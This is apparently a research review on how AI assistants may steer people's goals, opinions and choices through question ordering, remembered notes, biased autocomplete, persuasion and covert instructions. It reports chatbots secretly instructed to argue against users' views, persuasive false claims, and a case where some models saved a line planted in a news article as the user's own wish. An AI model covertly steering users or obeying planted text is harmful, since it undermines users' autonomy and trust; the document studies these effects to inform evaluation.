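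This question works for any item that the user values at least as much as the average of all n items. If the item's value is v and the overall average is m, the other items have an average of (nm − v)/(n − 1), and v is at least that large exactly when v ≥ m. No sequence of questions can make a below-average item win, because a user who always picks the group with the highest average never moves to a lower average. The average in this example is 5, so the questions cannot lead Tomasz to choose the choir.

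The order of questions also matters. If the assistant had offered the running club first, Tomasz would have refused it and been left with items worth 9, 6 and 4. He would then have refused photography, worth 6, because the other two items average 6.5. Yet whichever order the assistant uses, Tomasz never regrets an earlier answer, because what he chooses later is at least as good as any group he turned down seemed to be.

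Since the assistant doesn't know the user's values, always making offers in the same order can leave it with the item its owner least wants to sell. Banchio and colleagues prove that it can do better by choosing its first offer at random. With n items, it then earns on average more than 1/(n − 1) of what it could have earned knowing the user's values, or more than a third for Tomasz's four items. The best policy offers more profitable items at least as often as less profitable ones, so varied suggestions don't show that an assistant is neutral. An auditor can learn more by comparing how often each goal comes up with what the owner earns from it.

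Competition helps users in this model because the assistant has to show every item some of the time if users might leave. If they will stay and know nothing about the items it hides, the assistant's best policy is to offer only the owner's favourite. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio points out that the same control over questions is very useful when the assistant and the user have the same goal.

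The model covers choices among fixed items, and no experiment has yet shown that people behave as it assumes. Tomasz could ask what the "something else" is. But people choosing goals often don't know the alternatives, and a retired person who has never considered Portuguese is unlikely to ask about it.

### A stored preference that makes answers more directive

Many assistants save notes about their users, and a note about style can affect whether the assistant offers a choice. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions and changed only what the model remembered about the user. Twenty of the questions had no single right answer, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. Two other models judged whether each reply picked an option without explaining the trade-off.

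The models did this in 0–3% of replies when memory held only neutral facts. After Cahyono added the line "Prefers short, simple answers", the rate was 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 33% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 15% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 10% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 3% for GPT-6 Luna. For example, Gemini told a parent of two young children to take the train to Edinburgh instead of flying.

The effect was stronger when the note came from someone else. Cahyono asked the models to summarise a news article containing one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek always saved that line as the user's own wish for very short answers without warnings. They then picked an option in 80% and 95% of replies, respectively, while Claude and GPT-6 Luna never did.

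Each rate is based on only 40 replies, and Cahyono measured what models wrote, not whether anyone followed the advice. Still, someone who once asked for shorter recipes probably didn't mean for an assistant to choose their insurance. The note leads the assistant to give a single recommendation instead of two options with reasons.

### Suggestions inside text

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) measured how far biased suggestions shifted the opinions of 1,506 Americans who were writing about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, a third used a GPT-3 assistant instructed to argue for social media, and a third used one instructed to argue against it.

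People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by d = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 with the critical one.

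Haste explains only part of the effect on the essays. The shift was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still clear among those who took four to six minutes. Most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable, including many whose views it contradicted.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed participants to it. In 2026, several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two more experiments in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and others read a list of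 the AI's arguments before writing without help.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned one way on each topic. The writers' opinions moved towards the suggestions, but the comparison group's did not.

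The shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale. It was larger than the effect of reading the list, so new information can't fully explain it. It also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested text. Because these people chose to refuse the suggestions, they may differ from other participants, but the result still shows that counting accepted words is a poor measure of influence.

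Few participants noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers expected a warning to help, but in the second experiment, telling some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards did not reduce the shift in either group. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, that "nothing helped". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings also failed to reduce the influence of a chatbot instructed to take the user's side in personal problems.

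Several mechanisms could explain why writing with suggestions changes opinions. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to be consistent with it. The suggested arguments may also be easier to remember when people take the survey. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and the reactive writing that Bhat and colleagues observed would fit any of them. The 2026 studies also measured opinions only shortly after the writing.

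### AI against expert persuaders

Open argument can have larger effects than autocomplete. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main studies, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured the change against a comparison group who had chatted about something non-political.

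Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. Although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000, the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters improved only slightly. But when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, its advantage disappeared.

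The reason seems to be the amount of information. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 before the coaching. Limiting the AI's speed and length cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved. Accuracy mattered less, as false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

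A final study measured behaviour by having professional fundraisers and an AI system each try to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among the people researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. When people in the fundraising study made a new donation decision four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

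### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Those participants had agreed to a conversation about a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. Everybody spent four weeks getting used to it.

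For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while the open conversation moved it by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The uncertainty interval for the covert campaign's effect on the vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so that effect may have been zero.

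The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and after five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject.

The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade more openly to have much effect, which would make the persuasion easier for regulators and customers to notice. This conclusion is reassuring about a hidden campaign on one political issue, but much less so about a subject that users raise themselves.

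### Reconciling covert persuasion with autocomplete

Biased autocomplete moved opinions by nearly half a point in one sitting, about as much as the open conversation about basic income, but eight weeks of covert arguments moved them by a twentieth of a point. The best clue to this difference comes from a smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before the main one. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to be either favourable or balanced.

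| Experiment | How people encountered the message | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Biased suggestions while writing about social media | About 0.2 |
| Velez and colleagues, smaller experiment | Covertly biased chat about social media | 0.17, and 0.10 three weeks later |
| Velez and colleagues, covert group | Occasional mentions over eight weeks | 0.03 |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | One direct argument | 0.36 |

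When people had to spend time on the topic of social media, the covertly biased chatbot had nearly as much effect as the biased writing assistant, so being covert doesn't by itself make persuasion weak. The eight-week effect was probably small mainly because basic income seldom came up and received little attention when it did. The passages naming it totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

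The rarity of covert arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Even among people who received one, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose earlier chats offered more openings weren't more persuaded. A remark about basic income is easy to ignore in a chat about household bills. In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, the suggestion appeared just as people were deciding what they thought about the subject.

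Timing probably contributes too. People were surveyed within minutes of the essays and the open conversation, whereas many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10. This group wasn't randomly selected, since people chose what to talk about, but the result fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

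The chatbot in the basic income study always argued against the user's existing view, except when the user was neutral, whereas the writing assistant in the 2023 experiment agreed with many users from the start.

### From opinions and purchases to goals

An assistant has more opportunities to suggest goals than to promote a policy, because people often ask it about their own plans. The receptionist, for example, brought up her career herself. For conversations like hers, the experiments in which people concentrated on a topic are a better guide than the eight-week result. Proactive assistants can also bring up goals without being asked, although users can ignore them.

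Pursuing a goal takes more effort than changing an opinion. A person can agree with a chatbot about basic income and never act on it, but becoming a nurse takes years. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action. A 10-point change in opinion therefore doesn't imply a 10-point change in career plans.

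The lasting effect of persuasion about life goals depends largely on how soon the person acts. If the receptionist does nothing for six months, most of the effect of one persuasive conversation will probably have faded, but if she resigns the same week, the consequences will outlast her enthusiasm. In the donation study, a brief effect was enough to get people to give money, although the most they could lose was £1.

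Purchases are most informative about choices between options that a person likes almost equally. The soil science student with ten decent project ideas faces a similar choice to a reader with a catalogue of acceptable books, and a recommendation could easily determine which project the student picks. Supervisors and reviewers will reject some bad projects, but they have less reason to object when an assistant steers a student from one good project to another.

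The autocomplete experiments come closest to creative work, because a suggested plot twist also enters the draft and influences what the novelist writes next. The comparison is still weak, since participants wrote for only a few minutes about subjects someone else had chosen, whereas the novelist will reread the book many times and can still cut the twist. But the twist may last longer than an opinion changed in an experiment, because it stays on the page until somebody removes it.

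### A randomised trial of goals

A trial could measure the effect on goals directly by combining features of these experiments. Suppose researchers recruit adults who are looking for a project for the next three months and would like help from an assistant. The trial could then run as follows:

1. Several weeks before anyone uses the assistant, participants write down their current goals and rate 40 possible ones, such as learning to sing or writing a family history. Asking early makes it less likely that people will stick to an answer just to be consistent.
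2. For each person, a computer secretly draws one target goal from those that the person rated as acceptable but hadn't listed. The draw includes people who will receive no suggestion, so that researchers know how often they take up a target goal anyway.
3. The computer assigns each person to one of five groups. The first uses no assistant, and the second uses one that helps without promoting anything. In the third, the assistant lists the target first among several goals, in neutral words. In the fourth, it writes the target into a draft plan. In the fifth, it argues openly for the target.
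4. A day later, and again after three months, participants state their goals in their own words. People who don't know the target or the group then judge whether each answer includes it.

The effect of promotion is the share of people in a group who adopt their target, minus the share who do so with the neutral assistant. Comparing the neutral assistant with no assistant would show whether the conversation itself changes what people pursue. The analysis includes everyone, even people who never saw the suggestion, because a suggestion that rarely reaches people has little effect in practice.

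Choosing the target goals at random prevents researchers from mistaking a popular goal for an effective suggestion. If half the participants wanted to get fitter anyway, an assistant that promoted fitness to everybody would look very persuasive. The design measures how far an assistant could move people if it tended to promote particular goals. It can't show whether a real product has that tendency, since the computer chooses the goals here.

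The trial would need to be large. If 5% of people would adopt the target with the neutral assistant, researchers would need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, and about 1,050 per group for the same chance of detecting a rise to 8%. Results from the government nudge trials suggest that researchers should plan for the smaller effect, especially in the group where the assistant only changes the order.

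Research and creative goals would need separate trials, with doctoral students choosing a side project or writers choosing a premise for a short story. The targets should be harmless, and participants should know in advance that the assistant may try to influence their plans. Knowing this could make them more cautious than ordinary users, though warnings did little to protect people in the autocomplete experiments.

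Participants might also write down a goal just to please the researchers. A choice with a small cost, such as between £20 in cash and £20 towards the project, would help identify those who mean it. At the three-month follow-up, researchers should also ask participants what they have done, as goal-setting trials do.

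## Checking whether people adopt and act on suggested goals

Four experiments have directly tested AI help with personal goals. They measured how good the goals were, how people felt about them and, in two of the experiments, what people said they had done about them two weeks later. None measured how far an assistant can move people towards a goal it promotes, as the trial outlined above would.

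### An app that favoured small, quick goals

Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, built a web app to help people decide which of their goals to work on next. Users first entered the most important thing they wanted to get done in their lives, which counted as 100%. They then added other goals, rated each one's value as a percentage of the first, divided the goals into milestones and estimated the hours of work. A planning algorithm assigned points to the milestones, and the app recommended the goal whose milestone earned the most points per hour.

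Users had entered every goal themselves, and the app only suggested which to put first. This is a narrower kind of influence than suggesting a goal the user hadn't stated, such as nursing for a hotel receptionist.

Points per hour may be a poor rule for choosing goals. Suppose Ingrid, a retired surveyor, wants above all to write a history of her village. Ignoring milestones for simplicity, we divide the value of each of her goals by the hours it needs.

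| Ingrid's goal | Value | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew her passport | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Clear out the shed | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Learn to swim | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Write the history | 100 | 800 | 0.125 |

The passport ranks first and the book last. The book would need a value above 1,600 to rank above the passport, but the scale stops at 100. Even a task with a value of 1 ranks above the book if it takes less than eight hours. This would do little harm if Ingrid had only these four goals, since the other three would delay the book by just 56 hours. But new small tasks turn up every week, so she might never start writing.

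Lieder and colleagues randomly assigned 259 people to get the app's recommendation, get a random pick from the goals they had entered, or name their own goals without the app. People rated the app's recommendations as slightly less useful and slightly less interesting than the random picks. They also rated the recommended goals as more achievable than the third group rated its own. The researchers had hoped to direct people towards far-sighted goals, but concluded that the time estimates had usually outweighed the values. They suspected that a scale from 1% to 100% had made important goals look too similar to minor ones.

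On a scale from −3 to 3, average satisfaction was 0.61 with the app's recommendations and 0.57 with the random ones, so asking users if they were satisfied wouldn't have revealed the problem. This is a good reason to use random suggestions as a baseline.

The app looks much worse when compared with self-chosen goals. People planned to spend a median of 2 hours in the next week on the goal it recommended, while those who chose their own goal planned to spend 8. Median motivation was 6.3 out of 10 for recommended goals and 8 for self-chosen ones. But motivation was about as low for randomly picked goals, at 6, so the points-per-hour rule doesn't explain that gap. People may have disliked having a goal chosen for them. They may also have received a less important goal, since the self-chosen group rated the goal they considered most important that week, while the app chose from a list of at least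 five.

The gap in planned hours also comes partly from the method, because a small goal doesn't need eight hours. The researchers recorded only plans, so the experiment can't show what anyone did.

### Two ways to measure whether a goal is one's own

Lieder and colleagues also measured self-concordance, or how much a goal reflects a person's lasting interests and values rather than outside pressure. The median score was 2 for the app's recommendations and 4 for self-chosen goals.

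To measure it, researchers ask people to rate four reasons for pursuing a goal. Intrinsic reasons are about enjoyment, and identified reasons are about believing that the goal matters. Introjected reasons are about avoiding guilt or shame, and external reasons are about other people's wishes or rewards. The score is

self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external).

Suppose the receptionist rates her reasons for becoming a nurse from 1 to 5. She expects to enjoy the work (4), thinks it is important (5), feels some guilt about her father (3) and feels no pressure from anyone else (1). Adding the first two ratings and subtracting the last two gives a score of (4 + 5) − (3 + 1) = 5. If guilt were her main reason, the ratings might be 2, 4, 5 and 1, and the score would be (2 + 4) − (5 + 1) = 0.

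Psychological ownership is the feeling that a goal is one's own. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, measured it by asking people how far they agreed with four statements, such as "I feel like these are *my* goals". They describe how this feeling can come from putting effort into something, knowing it well and having control over it. Someone can feel that a trivial goal is theirs because they wrote it, or that a goal that suits their values was imposed on them.

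Neither measure shows where a goal came from. A person thoroughly persuaded by an assistant could still enjoy the goal, believe in it and feel it was their own. High scores therefore can't rule out steering, though low scores suggest the person hasn't fully accepted the goal.

### When the AI writes the goals

Chi and colleagues tested how having a language model write people's goals affects their ownership of those goals. Around New Year 2026, they recruited 470 American adults who hadn't yet made resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year. Half then read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three goals based on their reflection. For the other half, GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals from the reflection, and participants had to retype them word for word.

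| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Form, by SMART criteria (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Confidence in achieving the goals (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The figures on whether people acted on their goals come from the 332 people who returned after two weeks. People also remembered their own goals better, even though the AI-written ones contained more numbers and deadlines. At the follow-up, people still felt much less ownership of the AI's goals than of their own.

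Another AI model scored the goals' form, and human raters agreed that the AI-written goals were better. But a SMART score doesn't measure whether a goal suits the person. The receptionist might write "find work where I feel useful", while the AI might write "complete two applications to nursing courses by 31 March". The second goal would score higher even if she wants to work in a hospice office.

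Poor fit could therefore explain part of the result. Chi and colleagues attribute it mainly to ownership, which statistically accounted for 32% of the difference in action and for most or all of the differences in commitment, importance and confidence. However, they randomised who wrote the goals, not how much ownership people felt. If GPT-5.2 often chose goals that people didn't want, they would have felt less ownership of them and acted on them less, regardless of who wrote them. Giving some participants their own goals back in better wording would help separate the effect of authorship from the effect of fit.

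The retyping also limits what the experiment can show. Participants couldn't edit a goal, reject it or ask for another, so the experiment tests having an AI set people's goals for them, not having it offer a list to choose from. The soil science student who picks the seventh of ten project ideas has at least compared them. Chi and colleagues argue that retyping should, if anything, have made the AI's goals feel more like people's own. That may be right, but people could also find it irritating to have to copy out goals an AI wrote for them.

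The drop in commitment associated with lower ownership was about 55% larger for people with little general confidence in their abilities than for people with high confidence. This is worrying because, as Chi and colleagues point out, people who doubt themselves are the most likely to want help.

### Feedback changed goals more than examples did

In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) let people choose their own goals and compared ways of helping them work out the details. They randomly assigned 543 people in the UK to one of five chatbots. The simplest explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then let people type their own. A second asked scripted questions step by step. The other three used GPT-4o to add examples tailored to the user's goal, feedback on the user's answers, or both.

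Two coders scored each goal from 0 to 4 for having a time frame and a measurable outcome. They also scored plans from 0 to 4. A good plan links an action to a cue, such as "when I get home on Tuesday, I'll put on my running shoes". The table gives the average scores and people's own ratings of how strongly they intended to act.

| Chatbot | Specific goal | Good plan | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
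| Instructions only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Scripted questions | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Scripted questions and tailored examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Questions and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| Questions, examples and feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Scripted questions improved both goals and plans, and feedback improved them further. Tailored examples made no reliable difference on their own. Adding them to feedback made goals slightly more specific, but that result was only just statistically significant.

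These results don't show that AI suggestions have little influence on goals. The chatbot with scripted questions already gave general examples, so the comparison shows only that tailored examples did no better than general ones. The scores also measured how complete a goal was, not whether its content had moved towards an example. Coders would have given the goal of running 10 kilometres by June the same score whether the person copied it from the chatbot or thought of it alone.

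The feedback also suggested goals, as clarifying questions can. If someone wanted to get better at Spanish, the chatbot would keep asking questions until the goal had a deadline and a measurable outcome, though the user may never have wanted either. Because the coders then gave points for each, part of the improvement shows only that people answered the questions.

People who used the chatbot that offered everything had weaker intentions to act than people whose chatbot only gave instructions. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that working out the details may have shown people how much effort their goals would take, or made them feel less free. They add that lower commitment might sometimes be realistic and protect people from goals that don't suit them. The experiment had no follow-up, so it can't show whether people with better plans ended up doing more or less.

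### A coach and a questionnaire

In a separate trial, reported in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) did follow people up. They randomised 517 employed adults in the UK and the United States into three groups and asked everyone to set three career goals for the coming month. One group had no support. Another answered five written questions on topics such as their priorities and what gave them energy. The third discussed similar questions for about 22 minutes with Leon, an AI career coach that ran on Claude Sonnet.

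About two weeks later, people rated their progress from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support, all below the scale's midpoint of 4. The coach had a modest advantage over no support (d = 0.33), but its advantage over the questionnaire was smaller (d = 0.08) and could easily have been due to chance.

The trial doesn't prove that the coach and the questionnaire work equally well. Within the margin of error, the coach could be almost half a point better than the questionnaire or a quarter of a point worse. The final analysis included only 323 people. Fifty-three had abandoned the questionnaire in the first session, probably because the app made them spend at least 20 minutes on it. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient, which would make the questionnaire look better than it is.

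Self-concordance was similar in all three groups, at 2.04 with the coach, 1.92 with the questionnaire and 1.76 with no support, on a scale from −8 to 8. People may have chosen goals they already cared about, which would leave the coach little to improve.

Yet the coach seems to have changed which goals people chose. Although everyone was supposed to set career goals, 40% of the goals in the coach group were about something else, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group and 13% in the group without support. Fitness and health goals made up 15% of the goals in the coach group and about 1% in the other groups. This is the clearest evidence in the four experiments that talking to an AI system can change the content of people's goals.

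The researchers had told Leon to prioritize whatever users said mattered most, even when it wasn't their career. Many people may have already wanted to exercise more and needed only permission to say so, in which case the conversation was ideation. Consistent with this explanation, people in the coach group who set at least one non-career goal had higher self-concordance (2.39) than those who set only career goals (1.37). But Leon might also have proposed some of the fitness goals. Tracing who introduced each goal in the transcripts, as CoTrace does, could settle this.

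### Feeling answerable to a machine

People who had talked to the coach felt more accountable to the system for their progress than people who had used the questionnaire (d = 0.43) or had no support (d = 0.68). People who felt more accountable also reported more progress. Schimpf and colleagues conclude that accountability is the coach's clearest advantage over written reflection. But they didn't randomise how accountable people felt, and more determined people may both take a coach more seriously and do more.

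They connect the result to older research showing that people apply social rules to computers that communicate in ordinary language. Leon asked follow-up questions, responded to the answers and invited future check-ins, so users who didn't do what they had told it they would do may have felt a little as if they were letting someone down.

Feeling accountable to an assistant can help. A person who has spent years meaning to finish a qualification might be grateful for an assistant that asks for progress reports. But it could also become a burden, and the person may feel just as accountable for a goal that benefits the assistant's owner. A parent who accepted two runs in a weekly plan without much thought may feel guilty on Friday for missing them, even though the assistant suggested them.

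The formula for self-concordance subtracts guilt, so we'd expect the score to fall if accountability had worked mainly through guilt. It didn't fall, either on the first day or two weeks later, which is mildly reassuring about goals that people choose themselves. The share of comments describing the process as too pushy or unrealistic was 6.7% for the coach, 3.6% for the questionnaire and 2.9% for people with no support, but the numbers are too small to show much.

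After two weeks, people who had used the coach no longer felt more accountable than those who had used the questionnaire. An assistant that messages users every morning might sustain the feeling of accountability, which could help or harm them.

Evidence of pressure comes from a longer career programme for young adults. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts from a randomised trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking to a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly the same questions in a written journal. In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. They also scored a little higher on career flexibility, so some of that doubt may have been healthy open-mindedness, but the programme was meant to help people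 commit to a path.

The journal had one prompt for each decision, while the agent asked again if someone hesitated. In one exchange, the agent asked a participant to choose between seeking advice and applying widely for jobs, and the participant wanted to do both. The agent approved, then asked which they would realistically try first. The participant said they would seek advice, maybe next week. Just over half of these repeated requests produced a decision, but people worded those decisions less firmly than any others.

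The more often the agent asked people to decide, the more doubts they had about their plans at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier doubts. Nepal and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, because indecisive people naturally drew more requests. The correlation also wasn't statistically significant in the trial's smaller study. But it fits the idea that a decision made under pressure can look like commitment in a transcript but not last. The agent's frequent praise had no reliable link with any outcome.

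### Does resistance to imposed goals limit steering?

These experiments support two different conclusions about steering. People may resist goals that others impose on them, in which case an assistant can't easily change what they pursue. Or they may resist only when a goal feels imposed, in which case an assistant could steer them further by making them feel that the goal was their own.

Chi and colleagues' results are the best evidence for the first conclusion, because people did much less about goals that an AI system had written. They still acted on an average of 1.43 of the three, compared with 1.95 for people who wrote their own. We can't tell how much of that action the AI prompted, since someone whose reflection mentioned long walks might have gone walking anyway. The researchers could have got a rough baseline by asking people whether they had done anything towards goals written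 for a different participant.

People also often report following AI advice. In a UK AI Security Institute trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of asking for personal advice than the 75.6% alone, but it still relies on what people said they had done.

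In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, following the advice didn't produce lasting gains in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies. Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The study measured whether people followed advice, not whether they adopted goals, and much advice is about how to reach a goal someone already has. Still, more than 60% of people reported following advice that an AI model had rated as high-stakes. But people don't seem to follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

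This doesn't contradict Chi and colleagues' findings. People in the advice trial chose the subject, explained their situation and could act on whichever parts of the advice they liked, whereas those in the goal-writing experiment received three finished goals. Most commercial assistants work more like the adviser, so resistance to finished goals gives users only limited protection.

The evidence for the second conclusion is indirect. Chi and colleagues cite work by Joshi and Vogel in which people felt more ownership of AI-assisted writing when they had written longer prompts. In the writing experiments described earlier, people adjusted a biased assistant's sentences and felt in control. A week after working with a chatbot, people often forgot which ideas had been theirs. People steered by questions could also still feel that a goal is their own. A series of questions led Tomasz to a photography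 course, but he made every choice himself and would probably say the goal was his.

How dangerous this is depends on why people act on goals they wrote. If the feeling of authorship is enough, an assistant could easily produce it by letting users change a few words of a goal it had already chosen. If people act because they have thought the goal through, the assistant has to let them do that thinking, and some will realise that they don't want the goal. Chi and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation, since people who had worked out their own goals remembered them better. But ownership and careful thought went together in their experiment, so the results can't separate their effects.

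A trial could choose a target goal at random for each person and present it in one of three ways. Some people would receive the finished goal, some would reword it, and some would answer questions that led towards it and then write their own. If rewording alone made people much more likely to act, an AI system could steer people by making them feel that they had written the goal themselves. If only the questions had that effect, the researchers would still need to check whether people had considered alternatives or had followed a path like Tomasz's.

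*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* registers a randomised trial that compares career advice from people, from AI and from both among about 4,000 jobseekers. The trial also varies whether the AI stops at a recommendation or goes on to persuade jobseekers and help them act on it. Comparing these two versions could show how much of the AI's effect on people's careers comes from the suggestion itself and how much from the persuasion and help that follow.

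## Checking research and creative work for narrowing across many users

An assistant's suggestions can pass every check on individual users and still steer the group as a whole. Suppose 300 doctoral students in soil science ask an assistant for project ideas. Every list is sensible, every student chooses freely, and a year later they are all happy with their choices. But if most lists put a project on drought and farm bacteria near the top, 80 students might end up doing variants of it when only 15 would have chosen it unaided.

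To detect narrowing, an evaluator has to compare the students' projects with each other, because no single transcript would show it. The evaluator then has to compare them with the projects of similar students who had no assistant, since supervisors, funders and fashion also push people towards the same topics. Researchers have made such comparisons for stories, product ideas and scientific papers. Most of these studies measured what people wrote or what models proposed, and few measured what people went on to pursue.

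### Measuring how similar a set of ideas is

A common measure is average pairwise similarity. For n ideas,

S = Σ s(i, j) ÷ [n(n − 1)/2].

Here s(i, j) is the similarity of ideas i and j, where 1 means identical. The sum runs over every pair, and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. A higher S means a less diverse set.

Suppose four of the students each think of a project alone and then revise it with an assistant. Judges rate the projects from 1 to 10. The similarity of two projects is the share of three features (organism, stress and place) that they have in common.

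| Student | Own idea | Rating | Idea with the assistant | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Bacteria, drought, gardens | 5 | Bacteria, drought, farmland | 7 |
| Piotr | Earthworms, road salt, verges | 6 | Bacteria, drought, verges | 7 |
| Lucia | Fungi, drought, forests | 4 | Fungi, drought, farmland | 6 |
| Sam | Mites, flooding, rice fields | 5 | Bacteria, flooding, farmland | 8 |

Four students form six pairs, and each pair can match on three features, so there are 18 possible matches. The students' own ideas have one match, so S = 1/18, or about 0.06. The later ideas have nine, so S = 9/18, or 0.5. Every project has improved and the average rating has risen from 5 to 7, but nobody now studies earthworms, mites or road salt.

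Most studies measure similarity with embeddings rather than by comparing features by hand. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This is quick, but the result also depends on wording. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people both suggested eating more fruit, but their answers had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. When Deng and colleagues instead sorted ideas into categories by meaning, people's ideas were still more diverse than the model's, but embeddings had made the gap look two to three times as large.

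A similarity score also means little without a comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a prominent claim that different companies' models converge on the same answers. The original researchers had treated a similarity above 0.8 as convergence. The paper found that answers to the same prompt typically scored 0.70–0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and that 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was still some convergence, but much less than the original study had suggested by using answers to unrelated prompts as its comparison.

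### Stories, toys and metaphors

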